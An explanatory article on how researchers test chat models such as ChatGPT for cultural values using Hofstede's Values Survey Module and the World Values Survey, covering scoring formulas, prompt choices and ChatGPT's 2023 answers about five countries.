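# Cultural values in ChatGPT's answers about China, Japan, Germany and Spain

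## What do national value surveys measure in people?

Chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions about work, family and what matters in life for people in nearly every country. Since 2023, researchers have tried to establish whose values those answers resemble. They usually give the model a questionnaire that social scientists wrote to compare nations, then compare its answers with people's. In a well-known early test, researchers used 24 questions by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede to ask ChatGPT about Americans, Chinese, Germans, Japanese and Spaniards, and concluded that the model fitted American culture best. How informative such a result is depends first on the questionnaire and on what its scores mean when people fill it in.

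### Values and national averages

In this research, a value is a broad preference for one state of affairs over another, such as secure employment over interesting work, or saving money over helping a friend. Values are more general than opinions on particular issues, and researchers assume that they change slowly. In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) say that comparative studies focus on values rather than practices and symbols because of this stability. A value survey asks people what they find important or right so that researchers can compare groups. The averages for a country make up its national value profile.

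An average of this kind is a poor guide to any one person's values. Suppose 100 people in each of two countries rate the importance of having enough time for home life, from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or none). In the first country, 50 people choose 1, 30 choose 2 and 20 choose 3, which gives an average of 1.7. In the second, the split is 30, 40 and 30, and the average is 2.0. That is a sizeable gap by the standards of this research, equal to about ten points on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 100. Yet if one person is picked at random from each country, the person from the first country will rate home life as more important in only 44% of cases. The person from the second will rate it as more important in 23% of cases, and the two will give the same answer in the remaining third.

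Caution about individuals is also needed because Hofstede looked for questions whose average answers rise and fall together from country to country, and these answers need not go together within one country. A Spaniard who cares about job security, for example, may or may not care what the family thinks of the job. Users of the questionnaire overlook this often enough that Gert Jan Hofstede (2018), in *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian*, a notice on the Hofstede website, begged readers to spread the word that the questionnaire is "*not* an individual-level questionnaire".

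### The Values Survey Module

Hofstede's data came from his former employer, the computer company IBM, which surveyed its staff around the world between 1967 and 1973. In a recollection published by the International Association for Cross-Cultural Psychology, IACCP (2019), he described more than 100,000 paper questionnaires from carefully matched employees in 40 nations, and how he gradually moved from analysing individuals to analysing country averages. This work produced four dimensions, which his book *Culture's Consequences* (1980) made famous. A fifth came from Michael Harris Bond's research in Hong Kong with a survey of Chinese values, and a sixth from later work with the Bulgarian researcher Michael Minkov. According to *Dimension data matrix* (2015), the page that carries his country data, Hofstede often said that "dimensions do not exist" and are a product of the imagination, useful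 for understanding.

Colleagues asked for the questions before the book appeared, and Hofstede sent them out somewhat reluctantly. The list became the Values Survey Module, or VSM, which he revised in 1982, 1994, 2008 and 2013. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 scored questions and six more about the respondent. Questions 1 to 10 concern an ideal job, and questions 11 to 14 concern private life. Questions 15 to 20 cover nervousness, happiness, freedom to act, health, national pride and fear of the boss. Questions 21 to 24 are statements to agree or disagree with.

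Every scored question has five possible answers, and the direction of the scale is easy to misread. On the first 14 questions, 1 means "of utmost importance", so a low number indicates a strong preference. On the statements, 1 means "strongly agree". On the question about how often people feel nervous, 1 means "always", but on the question about how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, 1 means "never". Some questions, such as the one on health, do not ask about values.

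Each dimension is based on four questions. In the table, *m* followed by a number is a group's average answer to the question with that number, and *C* is a constant. The formulas come from the manual, as reproduced in *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026). Masoud and colleagues give the second weight for masculinity as 25 instead of 35, which looks like a misprint.

| Dimension | In a country with a high score, people tend to | Sample question | Formula |
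|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | accept and expect an unequal distribution of power, even if they have little of it | How often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? (20) | 35(m7 − m2) + 25(m20 − m23) + C |
| Individualism | look after themselves and their immediate family, with loose ties to larger groups | How important is sufficient time for personal or home life? (1) | 35(m4 − m1) + 35(m9 − m6) + C |
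| Masculinity | prize achievement, assertiveness and material success | How important are chances for promotion? (10) | 35(m5 − m3) + 35(m8 − m10) + C |
| Uncertainty avoidance | feel uncomfortable with ambiguous or unknown situations | Is it wrong to break a company's rules even in its own interest? (24) | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C |
| Long-term orientation | favour thrift and effort as preparation for the future | How important is thrift? (14) | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) + C |
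| Indulgence | feel free to enjoy life and have fun | How important is keeping time free for fun? (11) | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) + C |

The formulas all subtract one average from another, and the signs can be confusing at first because low numbers often mean strong agreement. The individualism score rises when people care more about time for home life (question 1) than about job security (4), and more about interesting work (6) than about a job that family and friends respect (9). The power distance score rises when people care more about having a boss they can respect (2) than about being consulted by their boss (7), when subordinates are often afraid to speak up (20), and when people reject the idea of having two bosses (23).

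Masculinity contrasts recognition (3) and promotion (10) with pleasant colleagues (5) and a desirable place to live (8). The name comes from Hofstede's idea that some societies expect men to be tough and women modest, while in "feminine" societies these emotional roles overlap. Uncertainty avoidance combines frequent nervousness (15) and poor health (18) with the beliefs that a good manager needs precise answers (21) and that nobody should break the rules (24).

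The two dimensions added later, long-term orientation and indulgence, use the least obvious questions. Long-term orientation rises with the weight people give to thrift (14) and persistent effort (22). It falls with the importance of doing a service to a friend (13) and with pride in one's country (19), so a very patriotic nation looks short-term. Indulgence rises with fun (11) and happiness (16), and falls with the wish for moderation (12) and with obstacles to doing what one wants (17).

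Because of the weights, a group's score changes by 25, 35 or 40 points if everyone in it changes their answer to a single question by one step. In principle, power distance scores could span 480 points and indulgence scores 600. Published country scores fall within a range of roughly 100 points because the averages of large groups lie close together. In a group of 50, the sample size the manual recommends, one person changing one answer by one step shifts the score by less than a point.

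Hofstede's survey has only four questions per dimension, and Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, found that answers to the questions for three of the dimensions correlate weakly with one another. The official download page, *VSM 2013*, also offers translations that volunteers submitted and nobody on Hofstede's side checked for quality. These include Simplified Chinese, German and Japanese, but the only Spanish version comes from El Salvador.

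### The constant and the matched-sample rule

The constant in each formula is a number that the researcher adds to every score on a dimension to shift the scale. Suppose two groups of nurses from different countries score 22.5 and −3 on power distance before the addition. A constant of 30 makes their scores 52.5 and 27, and a constant of 50 makes them 72.5 and 47. The finding is the gap between the groups, which is 25.5 points in both cases. Researchers may choose the constant to bring all scores between 0 and 100 or, as Masoud and colleagues note, to anchor new data to Hofstede's older figures. The constants behind the published country scores are not reported, which is a serious problem for anyone measuring the distance between a model's score and a country's.

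A difference between countries' scores is meaningful only if the groups surveyed are alike in everything but nationality. Geert Hofstede set out this rule in *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), in which he complained about naive uses of his questionnaire, the VSM. His own study had compared people in seven occupational categories, all in subsidiaries of the same company, so that neither the job nor the corporate culture could explain a difference between countries. The VSM ends with six questions about the respondent's sex, age, schooling, occupation, current nationality and nationality at birth, which let researchers check whether the groups match. Sex matters particularly for the masculinity score because women on average give more "feminine" answers, so comparing a mostly male sample from one country with a mixed sample from another could produce a difference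 unrelated to culture.

Hofstede's example was a study by Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa, who gave an Arabic version of the VSM to 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah. They were surprised that the average scores differed from Hofstede's for the Arabic-speaking region, which came from 141 IBM employees surveyed between 1967 and 1973. Hofstede wrote that only similar scores would have justified surprise, because students in 2006 and employees around 1970 differ in age, occupation and period. He accepted the comparison among the seven groups of students as more or less valid. In his experience, new studies usually reproduce the differences between countries, but nobody should expect them to reproduce the scores themselves.

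This demanding standard rules out comparing new VSM results with a country's published score, which is the most natural thing to do with them.

### The published country scores

The scores below come from the third edition of *Cultures and Organizations* (2010), by Geert Hofstede, Gert Jan Hofstede and Minkov. *Dimension data matrix* offers that edition's data for download, in a version dated December 2015. By then the site's editors had trimmed a few values above 100, none of them for these five countries.

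| Country | Power distance | Individualism | Masculinity | Uncertainty avoidance | Long-term orientation | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 91 | 62 | 46 | 26 | 68 |
| China | 80 | 20 | 66 | 30 | 87 | 24 |
| Germany | 35 | 67 | 66 | 65 | 83 | 40 |
| Japan | 54 | 46 | 95 | 92 | 88 | 42 |
| Spain | 57 | 51 | 42 | 86 | 48 | 44 |

These countries differ much more on some dimensions than on others. The United States and China are 71 points apart on individualism but only four on masculinity, where Germany and China have the same score. Averaged over the six dimensions, Japan is 17 points from Germany and 18 from Spain but 27 from China, so the profiles don't divide into East and West. The United States and China differ more than any other pair, by an average of 39 points.

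According to Gerlach and Eriksson, the published data do not come from any of the revised versions of the VSM. For the United States, Germany, Japan and Spain, the first four columns come from the IBM surveys. Mainland China was not among the IBM countries, and its scores come from later work. Masoud and colleagues use scores of this kind as their benchmark but mistakenly describe them as the findings of the 2013 questionnaire.

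The consultancy The Culture Factor, formerly Hofstede Insights, publishes country scores online and replaced those for individualism and long-term orientation on 16 October 2023. The new scores draw on a survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* (Minkov, 2017) used that survey and concluded that a modern index of individualism supersedes the old one. The American individualism score fell sharply. The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions* suggests that growing inequality in the United States may explain the drop, or that the original score may have been too high because the IBM sample consisted mostly of white employees. Whether a model is "close to the United States" on individualism can therefore depend on which American score the researcher used. The company also renamed masculinity "Motivation towards Achievement and Success",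 without changing the scores.

The company's advice on reading the scores is sound but slightly inconsistent. As a rule of thumb, it calls countries that score above 50 individualist and those that score below 50 collectivist. But it also says a score is meaningless without a comparison, since a country scoring 43 is individualist next to one scoring 28 and collectivist next to one scoring 64.

### The World Values Survey

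Many studies of chat models use a different source, the World Values Survey (WVS), which researchers have repeated in many countries about every five years since the 1980s. The seventh wave ran mainly from 2017 to 2020. The WVS polls samples that represent each country's adult population, rather than matched employees of one company, so the differences it records can partly reflect one country having more pensioners or fewer university graduates than another. Its questions cover a wider range of topics than Hofstede's, including religion, family, politics, trust and tolerance. Because the WVS publishes the answers for each country and question, a researcher can compare a model's answer directly with what people in Japan or Spain chose, without adding a constant. Minkov also used WVS data to compute the scores for long-term orientation and indulgence in the table above, which were made for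 the 2010 book.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed a few WVS questions into two axes. The resulting Inglehart-Welzel map shows each country as a point. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People near the traditional end say that God is important in their lives, want children to learn obedience and religious faith more than independence and determination, think abortion is never justifiable, are very proud of their nation and favour more respect for authority.

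The other axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, say they are not very happy, reject homosexuality, avoid signing petitions and think they have to be careful about trusting others. People at the self-expression end give the opposite answers. The United States combines strong self-expression values with more traditional views than most rich countries hold. Japan and Germany are far towards the secular-rational end.

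The two systems overlap in places. National pride lowers a country's long-term orientation score on the VSM and moves it towards the traditional end of the map, and happiness counts towards indulgence on the VSM and self-expression on the map. But the systems divide values into different dimensions, so a model's answers can look American on one and not on the other.

### Why a chat model's answers could carry values

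A chat model learns from what people have written and which answers they prefer, not from an upbringing in a particular country. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. They then train it to behave as an assistant, typically with example answers and human feedback. People give this feedback by comparing alternative answers to the same question. A second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the developers adjust the chat model towards answers that the second model scores highly.

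Values can enter at both stages. In the first, the model learns from text that reflects its writers' norms, and Masoud and colleagues point to the weight of Western material in the training data. They also cite a small demonstration in which a language model trained on Bollywood films associated beauty in women with "fair" skin, while another model associated it with "soft" skin. In the second stage, values come from the raters' tastes and the developer's instructions about which subjects call for caution.

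Masoud and colleagues showed how much this later training can matter by comparing two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one tuned for English conversation and the other for Chinese. Both versions answered the VSM's question about national pride while playing people of different nationalities. The English version gave no answer for China or the Arab countries and "not very proud" for the United States, while the Chinese version answered "very proud" every time. These were small models that gave much the same reply to many questions, so the contrast does not measure Chinese or American culture. But the two answers for the American respondent are three steps apart on the scale, which alone makes a difference of 75 points in the long-term orientation score.

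## How is a value survey turned into a test for a chat model?

People taking the VSM imagine an ideal job, then circle a number from 1 to 5 to show how important it would be to have sufficient time for personal or home life. A chat model has no job or home, and it replies in sentences. Researchers therefore have to decide what the printed form leaves to the respondent, such as who is answering, in which language, and what counts as an answer, and each of these choices can change the score.

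### Which questions, and whose answers?

Researchers have little choice of questions with the VSM, because each dimension needs all four of its own, including those on nervousness and health. The WVS allows much more choice. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) gave both surveys to ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, using 39 of the 294 WVS items. They chose ten of these, on ethical matters such as abortion and suicide, because people's answers to them vary especially widely between countries. This makes national differences easier to detect, but it gives the most divisive subjects more weight than they have in the full survey.

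A survey question can also change meaning when researchers turn it into a prompt. *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the early test on five countries, kept the question about home life and its five answers but left out the reference to an ideal job. ChatGPT therefore had to judge the importance of home life in general, without the trade-off between time at home and promotion that a person choosing a job may face. Keeping the ideal job carries a different risk. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked Google's Gemini to reply as a Dutch person, it described a career leading bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields.

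If the prompt doesn't say who is answering, the model may answer for itself or for people, and the two answers can be opposites. Asked how important leisure time is, on a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), GPT-4 sometimes answered 1 and sometimes 4. Its explanation for the 4 was that an artificial intelligence doesn't need leisure. Averaging the two would suggest that leisure is moderately important, which neither answer said. Other models showed the same pattern. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn excluded prompts that didn't specify who was answering from every analysis except the count of usable replies. They point out that most earlier studies had used such prompts.

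Researchers usually assign the model a role. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked for a reply "from the perspective of a human" in one version and from that of an American, Chinese or German person in others. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024), Zhong, Yun and Sun gave each of their six models 54 roles, combining nine nationalities, two genders and three ages. Although these roles resemble matched samples, each set of 54 comes from a single model, and Gert Jan Hofstede's warning that the VSM is not for individuals applies to that model as much as to a single person.

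Cao and colleagues avoided roles and asked about "an average Japanese" in the third person, so as not to attribute an identity to ChatGPT. This is a reasonable precaution, but it turns a question about the respondent's own preferences into a factual question about what Japanese people want from a job. Many of ChatGPT's replies about Americans accordingly begin by mentioning "various surveys". An accurate answer would show that the model has knowledge of Japan, not that it has Japanese values. Roles don't remove the problem, since a model may play a nationality as a caricature, as when Meta's Llama, answering as a Russian, began several replies with "Comrade".

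### The question in five languages

Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT the question about home life in English for all five countries. They also asked it in Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish for the corresponding countries, using translations from the Hofstede website. The table gives the wording, a literal English version, and two of the five answers.

| Language | Question 1 | Answer 1 | Answer 3 |
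|---|---|---|---|
| English | have sufficient time for your personal or home life | of utmost importance | of moderate importance |
| Chinese | 为个人生活或家庭生活留有充足的时间 (leave ample time for personal or family life) | 最重要 (most important) | 一般重要 (of average importance) |
| German | genügend Zeit für sich persönlich oder für Ihr Privatleben zu haben (have enough time for yourself or your private life) | von höchster Wichtigkeit (of the highest importance) | ziemlich wichtig (fairly important) |
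| Japanese | 自分のための時間、家族と過ごす時間が十分にあること (have enough time for yourself and time to spend with family) | 最優先的に重視する (give it top priority) | 重視する (value it) |
| Spanish | Tener suficiente tiempo personal o tiempo familiar (have enough personal time or family time) | de extrema importancia (of extreme importance) | de moderada importancia (of moderate importance) |

"Home life" becomes "family life" in the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish translations of the survey, but "private life" in the German one. The answer options differ more. In English, respondents can easily rate several things "of utmost importance", but the Chinese wording is "most important", which they may hesitate to choose for more than one thing. The third option is lukewarm in English and clearly positive in Japanese.

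Asked in English, ChatGPT said that the average Japanese person considers time for home life a top priority, which counts as answer 1. Asked in Japanese, it wrote that time for oneself and time with family both matter, and concluded that people "value it", which is the Japanese label for answer 3. Cao and colleagues present this as a case in which the language changed the answer. But the Japanese label is also a natural way to finish a sentence about something people care about, so part of the two-step gap may come from the translation. The Japanese example prompt also differs in wording, because it refers to "Japanese people" and leaves out "average".

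The official translations of the WVS don't always match each other. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that "having casual sex" became sex with frequently changing partners in the German version and sex outside marriage in the Arabic one. They kept these translations because the survey respondents had answered the same wording. For the parts they wrote themselves, they used machine translation corrected by native-speaking volunteers, and they translated each recurring phrase only once so that it was identical in every prompt.

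Another difficulty is that a prompt in Spanish doesn't point specifically to Spain, as the Salvadoran translation on *VSM 2013* illustrates, just as a prompt in English doesn't point specifically to the United States. Language affects people's answers too. According to *Macedonian translation of VSM 2013 on* (2017), another notice on the Hofstede website, people typically give blander answers in a foreign language than in their own.

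### Written answers and word probabilities

Without further instructions, a chat model may answer a five-point question with a paragraph of qualifications. Cao and colleagues asked the model to select one of the given choices and repeated the question until it gave an explicit answer. Zhong and colleagues asked for the number of the chosen answer and a reason, in a fixed format that a computer can read. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn told the model they already knew it was an AI without preferences and asked it not to repeat that. They then asked it to write only "my answer is X".

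Some researchers use the probabilities behind a chat model's answer instead of the written answer itself. At each point in a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Researchers with access to these probabilities can see how likely each answer number is to be the first piece of the reply. A single query might give 60% for answer 1, 30% for answer 2 and 10% for answer 3. Estimating these percentages from written answers would require asking the question many times.

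The most probable first number is not always the answer the model writes. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn cite two studies in which the number and the answer differed, for some models in more than half of cases. This can happen when a reply doesn't start with a number. ChatGPT's reply on home life in the United States opened with "Based on various surveys" and gave the number 2 much later, so the probabilities for a number in first place would have described a reply that ChatGPT was unlikely to give. The method also makes it hard to compare languages, because models split Chinese, Japanese and German text into pieces differently.

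Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, labelled the possible answers with letters and made the model choose one. This always produces an answer, but it keeps refusals out of the data.

### Repetitions and settings

A chat model can give different replies to the same question because it chooses each word or part of a word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the model takes the most probable next piece almost every time, while at 1 it draws from the possible pieces according to their probabilities. Another setting, the system prompt, is an instruction given before the conversation that applies throughout it, such as "you are a helpful assistant".

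Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked every question 12 times. Six runs had no system prompt and six had the one just quoted. In each group, one run was at temperature 0 and five were at temperature 1. With ten models, 11 countries and four kinds of prompt, this produced 332,640 replies. On average, 87% of the replies to an identical question agreed with the most common one. The figure was 94% for Gemini and 76% for Llama, so a single reply from Llama is a much weaker basis for a score than one from Gemini. Cao and colleagues used ChatGPT through its website, where they could not set the temperature.

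Repeating a question measures how consistent a model's answers are. It doesn't add people to the sample, so twelve identical replies from a model playing a German don't mean that Germans agree with one another.

Researchers also have to decide what comes before each question. If the model answers all 24 questions in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the input for the next one. Kovač and colleagues showed that even irrelevant text can change its answers. Before each VSM question to ChatGPT, they placed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre, such as jazz or heavy metal. The genre significantly affected scores on four of the six dimensions, all but power distance and masculinity. In another experiment, ChatGPT scored higher on indulgence after a chat about jokes than after one about grammar. Kovač and colleagues and Bulté and Rigouts Terryn therefore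 ask each question separately.

### When the model declines to answer

Chat models sometimes respond that they have no personal values, or give irrelevant answers. How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the prompt. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn didn't specify a perspective to answer from, GPT-4 gave a usable reply in 55% of cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 80%, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen in 100%. When the researchers asked in English for the perspective of a particular nationality, GPT-4's rate rose to 96%.

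Missing replies matter more because they are spread unevenly. When asked to reply as a human, the older GPT-3.5 gave usable answers to 96% of the questions in Japanese, 67% in German and only 42% in Chinese, so a comparison of its "Chinese" and "Japanese" values would rest on different sets of questions. Across all the models, the question about national pride, which counts towards long-term orientation, had the fewest valid replies.

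Researchers have handled missing answers in several ways, all of which have drawbacks. Cao and colleagues repeated questions until the model answered, which leaves no gaps but hides how often it failed to answer. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn averaged the valid replies and dropped a question only if all 12 runs failed, which happened in 0.6% of cases.

Zhong and colleagues entered a neutral 3 for every reply they couldn't read. They also entered 3 for the questions on nervousness and health, whatever the reply, because these concern the respondent's own condition. The formula for uncertainty avoidance multiplies the difference between these two answers by 40. With 3 entered for both, that term is always 0, and the score depends entirely on the questions about managers and rules. On the question about home life, 3 means "of moderate importance", which isn't neutral. A model that calls nearly everything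 very important would therefore seem to care unusually little about any topic it had declined to discuss.

Unreadable replies also led Zhong and colleagues to change the test for two models. When asked to answer in Chinese, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave unreadable replies 24% of the time, and the smallest version 7%. The researchers then had both models answer the Chinese questions in English, so these models' "Chinese" results involve two languages.

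### From a reply to a score

The researcher then turns each reply into a number. On the question about home life, ChatGPT wrote that it was "very important" to the average American, which counts as 2. When a reply contained more than one answer, Cao and colleagues averaged them. For example, ChatGPT wrote that American workers would probably consider being consulted by their boss at least "very important" or "of moderate importance", which counts as 2.5.

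The researchers did not always apply the rule. When ChatGPT wrote that doing a service to a friend might be of "utmost or very high importance" to some Americans, the researchers recorded 1 instead of 1.5. This question has a weight of 40, so the American score for long-term orientation came out at −60 instead of −40. They also recorded the Japanese reply about home life as 3 in one table and 2.5 in another, which changes the individualism score by 17.5 points.

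The power distance score shows how the arithmetic works. For the average American, ChatGPT's answers were 2.5 on being consulted by the boss (7) and 2 on each of the other three questions: a boss one can respect (2), fear of contradicting the boss (20) and having two bosses (23). With the constant at 0, the score is

35 × (2.5 − 2) + 25 × (2 − 2) = 17.5 + 0 = 17.5.

The whole score therefore comes from the one reply that was hard to code. If Cao and colleagues had coded it as "very important", the score would have been 0, and if they had chosen "of moderate importance", it would have been 35. If ChatGPT had said that subordinates are sometimes afraid, rather than seldom, its answer to question 20 would have counted as 3 instead of 2, adding 25 points to the score.

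The question about home life counts towards individualism. For the average American, ChatGPT answered 2 on home life, job security and a respected job, and 1 on interesting work, which gives

35 × (2 − 2) + 35 × (2 − 1) = 0 + 35 = 35.

The score would have doubled to 70 if ChatGPT had called home life "of utmost importance", and fallen to 0 if it had said "of moderate importance". Either change is larger than the 24-point gap between the published scores of the United States and Germany. A single reply has this much effect because it stands in for a whole group of survey respondents. Asking the question 12 times and averaging the results would reduce the effect of one stray reply from 35 points to about three.

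Cao and colleagues swapped the labels for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance in their table of scores. The American scores should be 35 for masculinity and −40 for uncertainty avoidance.

The published scores include an unknown constant, so ChatGPT's 17.5 on power distance can't be meaningfully compared with the published American score of 40. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn also left the constant at 0. Their models' scores varied so widely that no single constant could have brought them all between 0 and 100.

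### Two ways of comparing a model with people

The available human data limit what a researcher can compare. For the Values Survey Module, only each country's dimension scores are public, not the average answers to each question, so nobody can check whether ChatGPT's answer of 2 on home life matches the average American answer. The World Values Survey allows such a check. A chat model has no age or occupation, so neither survey can provide people who match it on these traits. Under Geert Hofstede's matched-sample rule, the pattern of a model's answers is therefore a better test than their level.

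Most studies use a correlation to measure how closely the pattern of the model's answers matches the pattern of people's answers. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions.

A researcher can take one question or dimension and compare the model's results with survey results across countries. This tests whether the model's answers differ between countries in the same way as people's answers. On individualism, the published scores are 91 for the United States, 67 for Germany, 51 for Spain, 46 for Japan and 20 for China. A model with scores of 61, 37, 21, 16 and −10 would have a perfect correlation of 1 with them, although every score is 30 points lower. The constant doesn't affect the correlation because it shifts all five countries' scores equally.

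Alternatively, a researcher can test whether the model's overall profile resembles that of one country by comparing answers across questions. For example, if Germans consider divorce easier to justify than suicide, the researcher checks whether the model's answers show the same order, and does the same for the other questions. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn did this with 23 WVS questions, after dropping those on which answers hardly varied and converting the rest to a common scale from 0 to 1.

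The two comparisons can give opposite results. A model that gave the average German's answers whatever country the prompt named would match the German profile perfectly but could not distinguish Germany from China. Another model might put the countries in the right order on every question while matching none of their profiles. A model can also match several countries well. In the WVS data, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States have very similar profiles, and Japan's is fairly close, so a model that resembles Americans will tend to resemble Germans too.

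A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the nine nationalities were on each VSM dimension and divided the average spread in a model's answers by the average spread in the published scores. The result was 0.17 for the largest Llama 2 model, questioned in English. Its "Japanese" and "Americans" differed far less than they do in the published scores, however the model ranked them.

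The VSM is poorly suited to comparisons within one country, because researchers can add a different constant to each dimension's score. ChatGPT's scores for the United States are 35 for individualism and 17.5 for power distance, so individualism ranks higher. Adding 30 to power distance alone, as the formula permits, raises it to 47.5 and reverses the order. For this reason, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn used the VSM only to compare countries. Cao and colleagues instead made comparisons within each country. They set every constant to 0 and compared the rank order of ChatGPT's six scores with that of the six published scores.

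## What did ChatGPT answer in 2023 about five countries?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. By the end of March 2023, Cao and colleagues had questioned an early version about Americans, Chinese, Germans, Japanese and Spaniards. They expected its answers to have an American slant because English made up 96% of the training text reported for InstructGPT, a closely related OpenAI model. An earlier study had also found American values in GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed both ChatGPT and InstructGPT.

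### Two forerunners

In that earlier study, *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) used texts with a clear moral or political message instead of a questionnaire. They asked GPT-3 to summarise the texts and looked for changes in the message. One text came from a 2015 speech in which the German chancellor Angela Merkel defended the admission of Syrian refugees. GPT-3's summary called for limits on immigration. In another, Spain's equality minister presented feminists and the LGBTI movement as allies with a common cause. GPT-3 wrote that the LGBTI cause was not feminist because it did not focus on equality.

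Johnson and colleagues ran each test three to five times and found at least one altered message in almost every batch. They often judged the altered message to be closer to the dominant US values reported by the World Values Survey and other surveys.

Their evidence that GPT-3 distorted texts is stronger than their evidence that the distortion was American. For the Spanish example, they point out that an average of 44% of American respondents did not trust the women's movement, but that is a minority. GPT-3 also garbled a speech by Malcolm X, an American, and had great difficulty with Lithuanian. Only 1.5% of its training text was in German and 0.8% in Spanish, so some of the altered messages may just have been bad summaries. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which returns to this work, argues that GPT-3 gave the texts' moral content a different weight, which goes beyond misreading them. The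 researchers used only a few summaries, and they picked the texts and judged the results themselves, so this evidence can't settle the matter.

Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) did use survey questions, but with older models that fill in missing words. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, they turned the VSM and much of the WVS into sentences with a blank, such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ...", and compared the probabilities of "important" and "unimportant". They translated the sentences into 13 languages, each standing for one country, instead of naming countries in them. German is the only one of these languages that Cao and colleagues later used too.

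The three models' answers differed between languages, but these differences did not match the differences between the countries. In their main analysis, Arora and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' answers and the survey results on any VSM dimension or WVS topic. The models also often disagreed with one another.

### The three prompts and the scores

Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT about "an average Chinese", or the equivalent for another nationality, first in English and then in the country's main language. A third prompt, also in English, began with "In the Chinese culture setting" to check whether ChatGPT would answer a reworded question the same way. The United States needed no separate local-language version, so the study recorded 336 answers in total.

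The table gives the scores from the first two prompts and corrects the swapped labels for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Arora and colleagues also printed the formulas for these two dimensions under each other's headings, which may have caused the swap. The table also corrects the Chinese-language score for China's individualism. Cao and colleagues print −17.5, but the answers they recorded give −52.5.

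| Dimension | US, English | China, English | China, Chinese | Japan, English | Japan, Japanese | Germany, English | Germany, German | Spain, English | Spain, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 17.5 | 37.5 | 90 | −2.5 | 92.5 | 17.5 | 12.5 | −42.5 | 25 |
| Individualism | 35 | 52.5 | −52.5 | 0 | −17.5 | 0 | −17.5 | 0 | 35 |
| Masculinity | 35 | 0 | 17.5 | 0 | −35 | 70 | −17.5 | 17.5 | 35 |
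| Uncertainty avoidance | −40 | −7.5 | −47.5 | −35 | 42.5 | −60 | −47.5 | −80 | −20 |
| Long-term orientation | −60 | −40 | 20 | 12.5 | 22.5 | −12.5 | 25 | −20 | −15 |
| Indulgence | 75 | 60 | −20 | −15 | 0 | 75 | −40 | 42.5 | 55 |

With every constant at 0, these scores are only meaningful in comparison with others in the same row.

**China.** In English, ChatGPT described the average Chinese person as more individualist than the average American. It rated interesting work "of utmost importance" and a job that family and friends respect only "of moderate importance". In Chinese, interesting work dropped to moderate importance and a respected job rose to "very important". These two changes account for the entire 105-point drop in individualism. In the Chinese answers, the average person also cared less about being consulted by the boss, valued thrift more and was happy "sometimes" rather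 than usually or always. These answers are much closer to China's published profile, which has high scores for power distance and long-term orientation and low scores for individualism and indulgence.

**Japan.** Switching to Japanese raised power distance by 95 points and uncertainty avoidance by 77.5, giving the highest scores in both rows. The published scores also rank Japan first of the five countries on uncertainty avoidance. They rank it first on masculinity too, but ChatGPT's answers in Japanese rank it last. The answers in Japanese were also very uniform. The first six questions, on matters as different as job security and pleasant colleagues, all have a recorded answer of 2.5.

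**Germany.** In English, ChatGPT described an average German who wanted promotion and recognition above all and cared less about pleasant colleagues. These answers produced the highest masculinity score in the table. The power distance and indulgence scores were the same as for Americans. In German, nearly all the ratings of importance were 2 or 2.5, and masculinity fell by 87.5 points. Indulgence fell even further, mainly because ChatGPT said in English that Germans are usually happy, but its recorded answer in German is 5, or "never". That difference lowers the score by 120 points, but the answer is hard to believe of an average German and may be a coding error. In both languages, ChatGPT's answers gave Germans a lower uncertainty avoidance score than Americans, although the published German score is 19 points higher than the American one.

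**Spain.** In English, ChatGPT said Spaniards seldom or never feel nervous, which helped give them the lowest score for uncertainty avoidance. Their published score, 86, is the second highest of the five countries. In Spanish, ChatGPT answered "sometimes" instead, and the overall profile was close to the American one, with identical scores for individualism and masculinity.

### How often the answers agreed

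Cao and colleagues also counted how often two prompts produced the same answer. They describe answers as consistent when their scores are the same, but their percentages match the recorded answers only if answers half a point apart also count as consistent. The table also gives the share of identical answers.

| Prompts compared | US | China | Germany | Japan | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two English prompts, within half a point | 79% | 58% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
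| Two English prompts, identical | 54% | 38% | 38% | 50% | 29% |
| English and local language, within half a point | – | 79% | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| English and local language, identical | – | 29% | 33% | 25% | 13% |

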